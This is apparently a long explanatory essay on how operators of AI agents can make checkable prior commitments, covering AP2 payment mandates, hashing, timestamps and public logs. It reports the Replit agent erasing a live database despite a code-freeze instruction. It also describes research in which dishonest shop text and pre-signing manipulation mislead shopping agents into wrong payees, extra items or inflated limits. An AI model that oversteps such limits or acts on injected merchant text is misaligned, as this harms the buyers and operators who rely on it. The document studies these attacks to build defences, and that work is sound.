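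When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. But if they took a position before learning that they must explain it, they tend to look for arguments in its favour, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. This complicates the case for public commitments, because an operator's commitment is the sort of position that people defend. A manager who has signed a record with a 60,000-euro limit may argue in the morning that the limit was right and that the unpaid suppliers had sent their invoices late.

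In most of these experiments, people judged a person or a case in a laboratory, which is quite different from running an agent every night under the same boss. Still, the results suggest some easy precautions. Before the manager writes the record, the finance director can tell them that they will have to explain it, and can avoid announcing a preferred limit. The next morning, the director can ask how the manager chose the limit and what they did when the agent stopped. If the director asks only whether all the suppliers were paid, the manager has a strong incentive to defend the result.

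### Ways round a commitment

People in these studies seldom broke a commitment openly. They mostly used the leeway it left them, and someone running an agent has much the same leeway.

| Way round | Where it appeared | What it could look like in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision for later | "Ask" rules | "I will look at unusual payments" |
| Change the measure afterwards | Medical trials | Report the share of invoices paid and drop the unexplained ones |
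| Commit while already knowing the result | Trading plans just before earnings | Write the terms after a trial run on the same invoices |
| Cancel when the terms become inconvenient | Trading plans | Stop the run just before it triggers a report to the director |
| Make several commitments and use the best | Overlapping trading plans | Start four runs on different terms and file one record |
| Act outside the commitment | Share sales without a plan | Pay the awkward invoices by hand |

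Executives almost always obeyed the SEC's waiting period, largely because it is easy to check whether 90 days have passed. They also obeyed it literally, and many who used to sell within 90 days of adopting a plan now sell 90 to 120 days after. A manager with a limit of 5,000 euros per invoice should expect similar behavior, such as a colleague asking a supplier to split a 9,000-euro bill in two. Trial registration had no such simple test, and hardly anyone was willing to spend the hours needed to check compliance.

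The date of a commitment matters as much as its wording. Executives could once report gifts of shares long after making them, so they could pick a past date when the price had peaked and claim a larger tax benefit. The 2022 rule changes required prompt reporting. Kim and colleagues found that after the changes, share prices no longer fell following the reported gift date, which suggests that backdating had largely ended. A manager who keeps a commitment record on their own computer until morning could backdate it in the same way. Emailing it to the director at six in the evening prevents most of this.

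The SEC could reasonably make it harder for executives to cancel a plan to sell shares, but no rule should make an operator hesitate to switch off an agent that is misbehaving. The company can let the manager stop a run at any time and require them to tell the director the same day, with a reason. The director will then be able to see if the manager's cancellations always come just before a reportable breach.

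None of this applies to runs without a commitment. Trading plans are voluntary, and only about half of executives' share sales take place under one. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled eight studies of trials that began enrolling patients after 2005, when leading journals already expected registration, and found that researchers had registered 622 of 938 trials, or 66%. The operators who skip the record may well be the ones whose runs most need it. A company can stop operators from skipping it by having someone else control a locked payment account, but a freelancer working alone has nobody to do this.

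## Whether a commitment can cover what the agent will do

An operator can keep every promise in a commitment record and still get a bad result, because the terms may not cover what the agent does. The operator writes them before anyone knows which products will sell out, which suppliers will raise their prices or what the agent will read. Shopping is a good test of how much such terms can cover, since payment companies have had to work out in detail how an agent can spend money for a buyer who isn't present.

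In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for messages between agents, shops and payment companies. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in, now hosts further work on the standard. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, existing payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent buys instead, the shop can't tell whether the customer authorised that particular purchase. Under AP2 the customer signs a mandate that sets limits in advance, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against it.

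### Buying shoes while the buyer is away

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading a language model. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and leave the checking to conventional software. In the documentation's example, the buyer wants one pair of limited-edition shoes for at most $200 from one named shop. The specification itself, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work roughly as follows:

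1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits but don't yet refer to a particular cart. The open checkout mandate gives the acceptable product, the quantity and the allowed shop. The open payment mandate gives the $200 ceiling and the allowed payee.
2. A trusted screen shows both drafts to the buyer. The screen could belong to a digital wallet or a phone's operating system, but no language model may run it. The buyer confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs the mandates.
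3. Each signed mandate includes the agent's public key, a code that lets others verify the agent's signature. Someone who steals the mandates can't use them without the agent's matching secret key.
4. The buyer leaves. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop sends it a signed description of the cart.
5. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for this exact cart and one for a payment of $199.
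6. The credential provider, such as the buyer's digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the limits in the open one. If the payment is within them, the provider releases a payment token for this purchase.
7. The shop compares the cart with the open checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that cart and takes the payment.
8. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

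The mandates in the example expire after an hour, though the agent needs less than 20 seconds. If the agent tried to buy something else, the checks should work like this:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The shoes for $199 from the named shop | Goes through | |
| The same shoes for $206 | Rejected | The credential provider |
| The same shoes for $180 from another shop | Rejected | The credential provider, and the other shop if it follows the rules |
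| Two pairs for $190 | Rejected | The shop |
| Different shoes for $150 from the named shop | Rejected | The shop |
| The shoes for $199 two hours later | Rejected | Both |

The payment companies check the price and the payee, but only the shop, which wants the sale, checks the goods. A dishonest shop could skip that check and the payment would still go through, although the buyer could later use the mandates and receipts to prove the breach. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty. An organisation can impose limits on its own agents, but when they deal with outsiders it depends on shared rules, which may not exist on the open internet. The finance manager can enforce a payment limit through the company's own account, but can't make a supplier check an order.

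Older accounts of AP2 use the names from version 0.1, which had an intent mandate for the buyer's goal, a cart mandate for the chosen goods and a payment mandate. The open mandates now serve the purpose of the intent mandate, the closed checkout mandate roughly replaces the cart mandate, and the payment mandate now has an open and a closed form. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) uses the older names and describes the intent mandate as a free-form goal such as "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10". A person can easily understand that goal, but a simple program can't compare it with a cart as it can the lists and figures in the open mandates.

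### Which terms fit into a mandate

A payment mandate can limit the price of one purchase, the total spent, the number and frequency of purchases, the payees, the cards and the dates. These limits would suit the money terms of the invoice run quite well. The manager could allow up to 400 payments to existing suppliers, within the limits per invoice and in total, with the mandate expiring at seven in the morning. AP2 has no ready-made constraint for stopping after three mismatches, but developers can add new types if they define a data format and an exact procedure for testing the term. Counting mismatches could meet that standard. "Pay small suppliers first" would have to be made precise first, for instance by deciding what the agent should do when the last 500 euros can cover only one of two small suppliers.

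One of AP2's examples shows the same difficulty. A buyer asks for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The quantity and price are easy to express as constraints, but closeness isn't. If the venue numbers its seats, the buyer could list the acceptable blocks, but the tickets would suit the buyer only as far as the list captures what they want. Alternatively, a shop that isn't sure it can meet a request may bring the buyer back to confirm, which replaces the prior commitment with an approval.

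AP2 requires software to reject a purchase if it doesn't recognise a type of constraint. If the list of constraints is empty, the purchase passes because there is nothing to violate. A buyer will therefore probably discover a badly written limit when the purchase fails, but may not notice a missing one until the bill arrives.

Even a numeric limit can be misread. AP2's documentation defines the price ceiling as a whole number of cents, so the $200 limit appears as 20000, but its example of the same constraint gives a maximum of 100.50. A $200 limit becomes $2 if one program writes it in dollars and another reads it as cents, and $20,000 if the first writes cents and the second reads dollars.

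Limits on totals raise a further problem, because somebody has to keep count. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, examined the earlier version of AP2 at eBay. They noted that agents often retry failed requests or run several tasks at once, so the same valid mandate could be used to pay twice, or to pay the wrong merchant. In their simulation, a checker that verified only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of these misuses. A checker that also compared the task, agent and merchant, and accepted each mandate only once, stopped all of them. The design made this result almost certain, since the first checker could not detect a repeat. The more useful finding is that the extra checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so delay is a poor reason to leave them out.

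Version 0.2 addresses much of this problem by tying each closed mandate to one cart. It also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase while the first is still undecided. However, payment companies may reject such overlaps but aren't required to, so the duty falls mainly on software at the agent's end, which is odd because the system treats agents as possible attackers.

### Signing limits wider than the buyer wanted

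*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 across five set-ups, including one agent on each side, teams of agents, and a marketplace between the buyer and the actual seller. Eight threats rated high-risk, meaning a score of at least 7 out of 10, in at least one set-up. Each score averages a standard measure of technical severity with a measure of how much the agent's autonomy adds, then applies a small discount because the attacks are demonstrations. For example, misleading an agent before anyone signs scores 8.3 and 6.5 on the two measures, which gives 7.2 after the discount. Eight outside raters using the same method agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings.

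These scores assume that the operator has no defences. Aviv and colleagues also had to build their own test system because they found no complete public AP2 deployment. The catalogue therefore shows what can go wrong under AP2's rules, but not how often it does.

In one demonstration, a buyer asks for a camera for no more than $50 but signs a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the seller. A change to the agent's instructions has made its internal check too lenient, the merchant's terms provide a pretext for a higher ceiling, and one of the agent's tools returns a price range but no payee. The trusted screen describes the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, and the buyer accepts. When the merchant charges $80, the purchase passes every check without any forgery because it is within the signed limits.

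The trusted screen can guarantee that the terms were in front of the buyer, but not that the buyer noticed the difference, and the tests of approval prompts give little reason to expect that they would. Aviv and colleagues propose that the screen show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate names no seller, and refuse to sign a ceiling above the buyer's own figure. The last check would work only if the buyer typed the $50 directly into the trusted screen, because a figure passed through the agent could already be wrong. A finance manager who asks the agent to draft its own commitment record should be wary for the same reason.

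Another threat in the catalogue can arise without an attacker. If the buyer leaves out a limit, the agent may guess one instead of asking, and the guess may be too generous. Once the buyer signs the mandate, the guess looks like the buyer's own decision. In a dispute, the signature may then count against the buyer, whom the mandate was supposed to protect.

### Bad choices within the signed limits

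Louck and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation that a dishonest shop could attempt through product descriptions alone. The signatures stayed valid throughout.

| What the shop's text corrupts | Success rate | What dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looks up | 90% of 50 attempts | Taking the customer's identity out of the agent's hands |
| What ends up in the cart | 56% of 50 attempts | Comparing the cart with the shop's listing |
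| Which of two genuine products the agent picks | 73.3% of 90 attempts | Asking the buyer about the extra cost |

These figures describe determined attacks on lightly protected agents. Louck and colleagues improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds, starting from success rates of 32% and 14%. They measured the third attack on a newer Google model than the others, and it succeeded in only 23.3% of attempts on the older model, so the table can't be used to rank the attacks. They also tested the sample agent meant for buyers who are present, and Google's sample code left that agent's list of constraints empty.

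Choosing a different model helps, but a payment system cannot rely on this because the shop and the credential provider have no control over which model the buyer uses. The third manipulation's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The result also depends on how the text reaches the model. Google's consumer assistant rejected the misleading sentence in all eight trials when a tester pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 when it read the sentence on a web page.

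To defend against the first attack, the credential provider identifies the customer from the login session, so the agent cannot request someone else's details. To defend against the second, software keeps a copy of what the shop displayed. It accepts a cart only if every product and price matches that copy, the quantity doesn't exceed the request and the total adds up. Rephrasing the shop's text doesn't help a cart pass, because the software only compares values and checks sums.

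In the third attack, the shop makes a false factual claim, for instance about availability, and the agent picks the more expensive of two products at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues ran their comparison on 68 carts that this attack had corrupted, and it accepted all 68 because each cart accurately recorded the agent's bad choice. They could only refer such cases to the buyer, through a rule that requires confirmation whenever the cart contains something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68.

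The software also interrupted honest purchases. In 24 cases where the more expensive product was the right one, it interrupted the buyer in all 16 that had no stated budget and in none of the eight that had one. If the buyer has left, an interrupted agent buys nothing until they return, so stating a budget beforehand helps a lot. But a budget seems to preserve the protection only for purchases above it, although Louck and colleagues say that it leaves the protection intact. If a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount, a misled agent can pass over a suitable $120 pair of shoes and buy a $190 pair without the software interrupting a buyer who set a $200 budget. The rule also misses a promoted product that costs the same as the cheapest one, and it relies on the buyer reading the question.

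Louck and colleagues also calculated which purchases ordinary AP2 limits would have stopped, using recorded results from 27 models that they had misled with false claims. A list of allowed payees would have stopped all 634 purchases that sent money to the wrong party. A ceiling at the requested price would have stopped all 534 inflated charges and all 567 switches to a more expensive product. It would have let through all 597 unrequested extras, because the total stayed at the displayed price, but comparing the cart with the listing catches those. A generous ceiling would also have let through the 567 switches. The limits were not tested in a live trial, but the results suggest that the empty list of constraints caused more harm than any weakness in the signatures.

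Limits of this kind are better at capping a loss than at securing a good purchase. AP2's designers similarly write that constraints bound the worst case even if the agent chooses badly. An operator can therefore commit to a maximum loss with some confidence, but to the quality of the agent's actions within that limit with much less.

### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, the Replit agent erased a live database despite an instruction to freeze the code. The instruction was very clear, but the agent could still write to the database, and no program compared its commands with the freeze before they ran. A shopping agent under AP2, by contrast, can't pay until the credential provider has released the token.

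The wording would also have needed to be more specific. A software block that applied "freeze the code" literally might have prevented changes to the project's program files but still let the agent delete records about executives and companies, because those records are data. The user presumably meant that nothing live should change. People understand that without being told, but whoever sets up a software block has to list the systems it covers.

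An enforceable version might be that the agent's account can read the live database but not write to it from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, and that only a named colleague can restore write access. This is a promise about the operator's own conduct, and a reviewer can check it by looking up whether the account had write access on Saturday. The chat history shows only that the user asked for a freeze.

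### Tight and loose terms

Tight limits are a natural response to these failures, but they also stop purchases that the buyer wants. For example, a tight spending limit could block the purchase of the $199 shoes if delivery adds $7.

| Ceiling | With the delivery charge | Most the buyer could overpay on the $199 price |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Purchase fails | $1 |
| $210 | Goes through | $11 |
| $250 | Goes through | $51 |

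The $210 ceiling looks best only to a buyer who already knows about the delivery charge. A buyer who doesn't know has to guess, and the right guess depends on how much harm a failed purchase would do. Missing a pair of shoes does little harm, but a supplier who goes unpaid because an invoice was two euros over the limit may stop delivering.

Operators can sometimes avoid guessing a limit by tying it to another record. The invoices average 150 euros, so a flat limit of 5,000 euros would let the agent overpay a typical one by 4,850. If the manager instead limits each payment to 2% above the amount in the purchase record, the agent could overpay that invoice by at most 3 euros, and a legitimate bill for 4,800 euros would still go through. Comparing a cart with the shop's listing works the same way. Both methods need a record that the agent can't alter and software that can read it. A plumber's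 emergency visit may have no purchase record, in which case the manager has to use a flat limit or an escalation condition.

Buyers can also loosen a term without dropping it. A checkout mandate can list several acceptable products for one item, so that the agent may buy a red pair or a blue pair but not both. This takes longer than leaving the product open, but it leaves a dishonest shop much less room to exploit. It doesn't help buyers who want the agent to find products they haven't heard of, since they can't list those in advance.

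Terms that no program can test still belong in the commitment record. Software can't block a payment for violating "Prefer small suppliers when money runs short", but the finance director can ask about it afterward, and the agent may follow the term if someone puts it in the instructions. The manager should mark which terms software enforces and which depend on the agent's cooperation. Otherwise a supplier who reads the record could easily mistake the second kind for a guarantee.

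### Amendments, expiry and clearance periods

Operators can't foresee everything, so they need a way to change terms without altering the record of what they agreed to earlier. Changing a signed mandate invalidates its signature, so a buyer who wants to raise a ceiling from $200 to $220 has to sign a new one, and both versions can stay on file with their dates. But the old mandate stays valid until it expires. This matters more when the buyer is lowering the limit, because an agent that holds both a $200 and a $150 mandate can still spend $200.

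For the invoice run, an amendment should record the time, the old and new figures, the reason and who agreed to it. The company could also let the manager tighten a limit alone and immediately, since a mistake would only delay some payments, but require the finance director's agreement to loosen one.

An expiry date limits how long a mandate stays in force while circumstances change. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. An hour is plenty when the shoes are in stock, but far too short in another of AP2's examples, where the buyer wants the agent to wait until a pair drops below $100. That could take months, and with a mandate that long, the buyer might find another pair or run short of money before it expires. The buyer could instead sign for two weeks at a time and reconsider at each renewal, but might then miss a sale that starts the day after the mandate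 lapses.

Cancelling a mandate early is harder. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent's software let users manage their active mandates and notify them even when the agent acts alone. It does not settle how a buyer who signed through a separate wallet would withdraw a mandate in that wallet. Until someone settles that, a buyer who doubts the agent has to rely on the agent's own software to stop it.

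A clearance period delays the point at which the agent's decision becomes final. AP2's constraint on the earliest payment date could serve this purpose, although its documentation doesn't present it as a safeguard. In the invoice run, the agent could prepare payments overnight and the bank could release them at ten in the morning unless the manager or the finance director objects. The suppliers would wait a few hours longer, but the manager would see all the payments together and could spot a pattern, such as a run of skipped foreign invoices, more easily than in 400 separate requests.

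The delay is useful only if someone checks the list and can stop a payment. It also doesn't suit every task, since concert tickets may sell out during a two-hour wait, and delaying an urgent security fix leaves a company's systems exposed. But the research leader's agent could hold every message with an unpublished manuscript attached until the next morning with almost no downside, and she could still stop a draft from going to the wrong person.

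## How an outsider could check a commitment

Suppose the agent leaves a supplier's invoice unpaid, and the supplier asks what terms the agent was working under. The finance manager emails back a commitment record with a 60,000-euro limit, dated six o'clock the previous evening. The supplier has never met the manager and can't look inside the company's systems, and anyone can type a date in a file. The supplier therefore needs to check several things before relying on the record.

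| Question | What helps to answer it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the record exist before the run? | A timestamp from an outside service | When the run began |
| Who made it? | A digital signature | Whether someone else had the key |
| Has it changed? | A hash | Whether the terms were any good |
| Is it the only one? | A public log that ties each run to one entry | Runs that nobody registered |
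| Does it match what happened? | The bank's list of payments and the agent's log | Events nobody recorded, and terms that need judgement |
| Did the operator do what they promised? | Dated reports and records of who had access | Whether a report was honest or a check was careful |

The tools for checking commitments get weaker further down the table. An outsider can calculate whether a file has changed, but has to ask someone whether the manager looked at three mismatched invoices before restarting the agent.

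### Hashes, salts and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. A tiny change to the file produces an unrelated code. The documentation for falsify, a program that fixes test criteria in advance, gives an example in which someone lowers a pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80. The code starts with 9cb2a71b before the edit and 77559d46 after it.

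Hash functions work on exact characters, so "5,000 euros" and "5000 euros" give different hashes even though the amount is the same. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore calls for fixed rules on the order of entries, the character encoding and the format of times before anyone computes a hash. Without such rules, an honest manager whose software saved the file slightly differently would seem to have tampered with the commitment.

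A salt is a random number that the manager adds to the text before hashing it, so that nobody can find the text by guessing. The manager computes a digital signature from the file with a private key, and anyone with the paired public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but that person may not have been the manager if the IT department keeps a copy of the key.

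IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026) would require a registry to disclose who holds each key, such as the signer or a platform. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposed internet standard that expires after six months unless renewed. The draft would also require the public key to reach the checker by a separate route. If the record, signature and public key all arrive in one email, an impostor could have made all three. Within one day, two reviewers each found a mistake of this kind in the draft's own checking program.

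### The invoice record as a cryptographic commitment

The manager may not want suppliers to read the terms before the run. A supplier who knew that payments up to 5,000 euros go out without a human looking might pad a bill to 4,900. With a cryptographic commitment, the manager can fix the terms at six in the evening and show them the next day:

c = H(r || m)

Here m is the text of the record, r is the salt, || means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The manager publishes c in the evening and reveals r and m in the morning. The supplier then recomputes the hash and compares it with c.

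According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026), a commitment c to a text m must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open c as two different texts.

The salt keeps the record's contents hidden. Suppose a supplier knows the record's standard wording and everything else in it except the limit per invoice. Without a salt, the supplier could hash the text with every whole number of euros up to 100,000 and see which result equals c, which takes a laptop about a second. With a random 128-bit salt, the supplier would have to test each of those 100,000 guesses against about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Some prototypes omit the salt. The one described in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) identifies participants by a plain hash, and the paper lists the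 loss of hiding as a limitation.

Binding depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible texts than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. The manager can cheat more easily if nobody has agreed on the length of the salt. Suppose the salt ends in the digit 1 and the record begins "5000 euros per invoice". The manager can later claim that the salt was one character shorter and that the record began "15000 euros per invoice". The salt and record still join to form the same string, so the hash is the same. Fixing the salt's length in advance prevents this.

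A commitment also doesn't force anyone to open it. After a bad night the manager could claim to have lost the salt, and the supplier would have only 64 meaningless characters. The company can prevent this by giving the finance director a copy of r and m at six o'clock, or by treating a failure to open the commitment as a breach.

### Timestamps

The manager controls the clock on their own computer, so someone else has to supply the time. Under a widely used standard, the manager sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the record. Putting the hash on a blockchain can also show when it was recorded, because altering an old block without anyone noticing is extremely hard.

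A timestamp shows only that the record existed by a certain time. When falsify verifies a receipt, it prints a warning that the receipt does not show that the run happened after that time. For the invoice run, the bank can supply that evidence. If the timestamp reads 18:04 and the bank received the first payment order at 18:30, the terms came before the payments.

A company that tests an AI model on its own computers has no outside party, such as a bank, to confirm when testing began. It could run the test on Monday, see the model score 87%, register a pass mark of 85% on Tuesday, and present a second run on Wednesday as the real test, all with correct timestamps.

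### Eight records with different limits

A larger loophole remains even when timestamps are accurate, because a manager can commit to several limits and later reveal only one that fits what the agent did. For example, at six o'clock the manager writes eight records that are identical except for the total limit, which ranges from 30,000 to 100,000 euros in steps of 10,000. Each record gets its own salt, signature and timestamp. Overnight the agent spends 57,400 euros. In the morning the manager opens the record with the 60,000-euro limit and doesn't mention the other seven.

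The supplier's checks all succeed because the record is old enough, bears the manager's signature and hasn't changed. A single record with a limit of 100,000 euros would also have covered the night's spending, but it would have looked lax. Having eight records to choose from lets the manager appear to have planned the spending to within 2,600 euros. Adding terms would hardly make this harder, since ten yes-or-no terms have 1,024 combinations and a computer can hash all of them almost instantly.

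A public log makes the extra records visible because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If the manager's commitments count only when logged under the manager's name, the supplier can see eight entries for one evening and ask the manager to open them all. A stricter log would accept only one entry per run.

The manager could still invent eight run numbers, or file seven of the records under colleagues' names. Someone outside the manager's control therefore has to tie the run to one entry before it starts. The bank could ask for the entry's number before it opens the payment account for the night, and print that number on its list of payments. Any other entries would then make no difference. The research leader's secretary agent sends emails rather than payments, so her university's mail system would have to tie each run to an entry, and this would work only if someone else runs that system.

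Runs that never enter the log are a harder problem. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes that organisations regularly sign a statement of which systems their register is supposed to cover and how they looked for missing ones. An organisation can still lie in that statement, but it will have signed and dated a specific claim that an investigator can test.

### Independent witnesses

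Whoever runs the log could also cheat, for instance by deleting an entry or by showing the supplier one version and the finance director another. The IETF draft addresses this with a method from the public logs that browsers use to catch false website certificates. Every five minutes, the registry uses the same hash-pairing method as PunkGo to condense its whole log into a single code, which it then signs. An independent witness fetches this signed code, called a checkpoint, and checks a short proof that the registry has only added entries to the end of the log since the witness last checked. If the proof holds, the witness signs the checkpoint too and publishes it somewhere the registry can't edit. Two people who were shown different versions of the log will find out as soon as they compare checkpoints.

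A witness that has never seen the log before can't tell whether someone rewrote it earlier, so the draft doesn't count a witness's first signature as confirmation. The registry can also refuse to add an entry. The draft can't prevent that, but it recommends that the registry immediately give the sender a signed receipt, which the sender can use as evidence if the entry never appears.

These witnesses must be independent, and somebody has to run them. The draft's reference system serves a community of more than 600 AI agents, but nobody outside the project has yet built a checker from the written description alone. The system stores what agents have done and remembered, but no commitments from their operators. An operator's commitment is also a short signed code, so the same kind of log could hold it.

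### Comparing the record with the run

Once the supplier has the right record, someone must compare it with the agent's actions. The reviewer can check the money limits by adding up the amounts on the bank's list. For other terms, the reviewer depends on the agent's log, which may be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. As Brömme notes, a compromised system could suppress a real message and record a harmless substitute, whose hash would be valid.

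*Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes a certificate that a run complied with its rules. To make the log complete, it requires that only the program that carries out actions hold the passwords. If the invoice agent can reach the bank only through a program that logs every payment, it can't make an unlogged payment. The company's staff still can, unless the company revokes their passwords too.

An outsider may also want to check that the agent that ran was the one in the record. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's tools and can be traced to a named human. A checker can then use secure hardware to confirm which model ran, or rerun the model on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs. Rerunning works only if the model gives nearly the same answers each time. *ERC-8412*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is based on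 the opposite assumption, that hardly anything people pay an agent for can be reproduced exactly. Each assumption may hold for different tasks, since a checker can allow for small differences in wording when rerunning a model but can't repeat an agent's phone call to a supplier.

The operator's own promises leave the least evidence. A timestamp can show that the manager's report reached the finance director within 24 hours. Access records can show that the agent stayed off from 1.40 until 7.15, but not whether the manager kept the promise to examine the mismatched invoices before restarting it.

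### PRML and ERC-8412

Two projects apply these tools to the criteria for success. PRML is an open format for stating, before a test of an AI system, what the system has to achieve. A PRML file includes the measure, the pass mark, a hash of the test data and the seed for any random choices. The falsify program hashes the file and can obtain a timestamp and an entry in a public log. When someone later enters the result, the program returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered".

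For the invoice run, the manager could set the measure as the number of invoices the agent either paid exactly once or listed with a reason, and the pass mark as 400. This would be the manager's own commitment, though it covers only one row of the commitment record. The manager also types in the result, and the program cannot check whether a reported 400 is correct.

Few people commit to criteria in a way that others can check. PRML's developer read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. In a funding appeal on the site Manifund, the developer acknowledges that adoption of a checkable format is close to zero. The project publicly predicted that three outside contributors would join within 14 days, and none did.

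The appeal also sets a test for the project, which will go into maintenance mode unless a customer or another software project adopts PRML by 1 February 2027. The original deadline was 1 December 2026, with fewer ways to pass. The developer disclosed the change on the page, as an amendment should be, although it made the test easier. An assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which the developer considers the best objection so far. A hash adds little when both sides hold a signed plan, but it is more useful to people who weren't party to the plan.

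*ERC-8412* covers payment for work that somebody has to judge. Suppose the company hires an outside service whose agent recovers overpayments from suppliers. Before any results exist, the company registers a hash of its acceptance criteria and a list of obligations, marking which are required and which it may waive. When the work arrives, a verifier marks each obligation as met, waived, unmet or not applicable. If a required one is unmet, the contract software rejects any verdict that the work was satisfactory.

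The payer makes this commitment, which protects the service from a customer who raises the standard after seeing the work. According to the draft, a hash of the finished work shows only that nobody swapped it, not that it was good enough. The draft also presents the software rule as a remedy for the outcome switching seen in medical trials. But the verifier can still mark poor work as "met". Itemising the verdict helps mainly by letting an objector dispute a specific line.

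Public discussion of the draft has shown that even simple terms are hard to write for a machine. One reviewer imagined a contract that requires two optional items. The agent delivers one, and the other turns out not to apply. The work fails the rule, but the software rejects a verdict of failure because no item is marked "unmet". Another reviewer noted that the deadline for a verdict may pass during an appeal. In one set of disputed betting markets, the median dispute took 3.3 hours, but the median for disputes that went to a vote was 88.5 hours. A deadline set for ordinary disputes would count the slow ones as failures before anyone had decided them.

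### The Accountability Proof Block

When the invoice agent stops after three mismatches, someone has to decide whether it may continue. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, published in September, proposes a record for that moment called the Accountability Proof Block. It has three parts:

- The system fills in an evidence block with hashes of the agent's original permissions and of its log so far, a score for how far its behaviour has drifted, the time, the cause of the stop and a unique number.
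- The human fills in a decision block with their identity, their decision, their reasons and its scope. They may resume the run, refuse, or change the agent's permissions.
- The human's signature covers both blocks, so nobody can later attach the decision to different evidence.

Fernandez made 200 of these blocks and attacked each in nine ways, such as altering the evidence, forging the signature and swapping in another person's name. The checking program caught all 1,800 attempts. As Fernandez says, this follows from well-known properties of the signature method, so the test mainly shows that the program has no obvious mistakes. Sensitive decisions can require several signatures. The program rejected all 2,000 attempts to meet a two-signature rule with only one genuine key.

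In simulations, the system stopped 3,812 times. It recovered by itself in 2,012 cases and produced a signed block in the other 1,800. A program made the decisions in those 1,800 cases in place of a human, and under the default settings it always resumed the system. The checker also rejected evidence more than 300 seconds old, so a manager who wakes at seven couldn't sign evidence from 1.40. The system would have to prepare a new block in the morning.

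A block records a decision the human makes in the middle of a run, so it documents an approval rather than a prior commitment. Fernandez's format could easily record one if the manager signed a block at six o'clock with the account's settings as evidence. Fernandez also admits that a person with a valid key can sign a bad or even malicious decision, and that the block will pass every check. The signer then can't deny having made the decision. The block also preserves whatever the signer wrote in the "reasons" field, even if it is only "looks fine".

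### Governance records and intent declarations

Reilly's Internet-Draft covers what an organisation says about its own AI systems. Each record gives a system's purpose, the kind of human oversight and the role accountable for the system, and may list what the system can do without human confirmation. The organisation commits to each field separately, using a different salt for each, so it can open one field for an auditor without revealing the others. It can also erase personal data by destroying a field's text and salt, and the register keeps a record of the erasure.

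These are the organisation's own statements, but they describe a system and are not promises about a particular run. The purpose and the kind of oversight are public, while disclosing the limits on independent action is optional and those limits are hidden by default. A supplier could learn that a human oversees the invoice agent without learning about the 5,000-euro limit. Reilly admits that a register can't detect a determined liar and can only record the lie with a date and a name.

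Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that an agent declare its goal, reasons and confidence before each action. A separate component stores the declaration before deciding whether to allow the action, so the agent can't invent its reasons afterwards, though it can still declare false ones. An investigator could usefully compare 400 such declarations with the 400 payments, but the declarations would not include any promise the manager had made.

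| Design | Whose statement | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRML | The human's test of success | Before the run | Working software, almost no users |
| ERC-8412 | The payer's acceptance criteria | Before the results | Draft under discussion |
| Accountability Proof Block | The human's decision | When the agent stops | Research prototype |
| Reilly's governance records | The organisation's description of its system | At registration and after changes | Internet-Draft, expires 17 February 2027 |
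| Sato's intent declarations | The agent's goal and reasons | Before each action | Internet-Draft, expires 30 December 2026 |
| *The Agent Record* | The agent's history | As it happens | Internet-Draft, expires 13 February 2027 |

None of these covers a whole commitment record, but an operator could write one as a plain text file and use general tools to salt, sign, timestamp and log it.

### Proving that a decision followed a secret policy

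Some operators can't reveal their terms even afterwards. Suppose the company withholds payment on invoices that look fraudulent, under a rule it keeps secret because fraudsters would write their invoices to avoid it. A supplier whose payment is on hold wants to know that the company applied the same rule to everyone and didn't invent one for that supplier's invoice.

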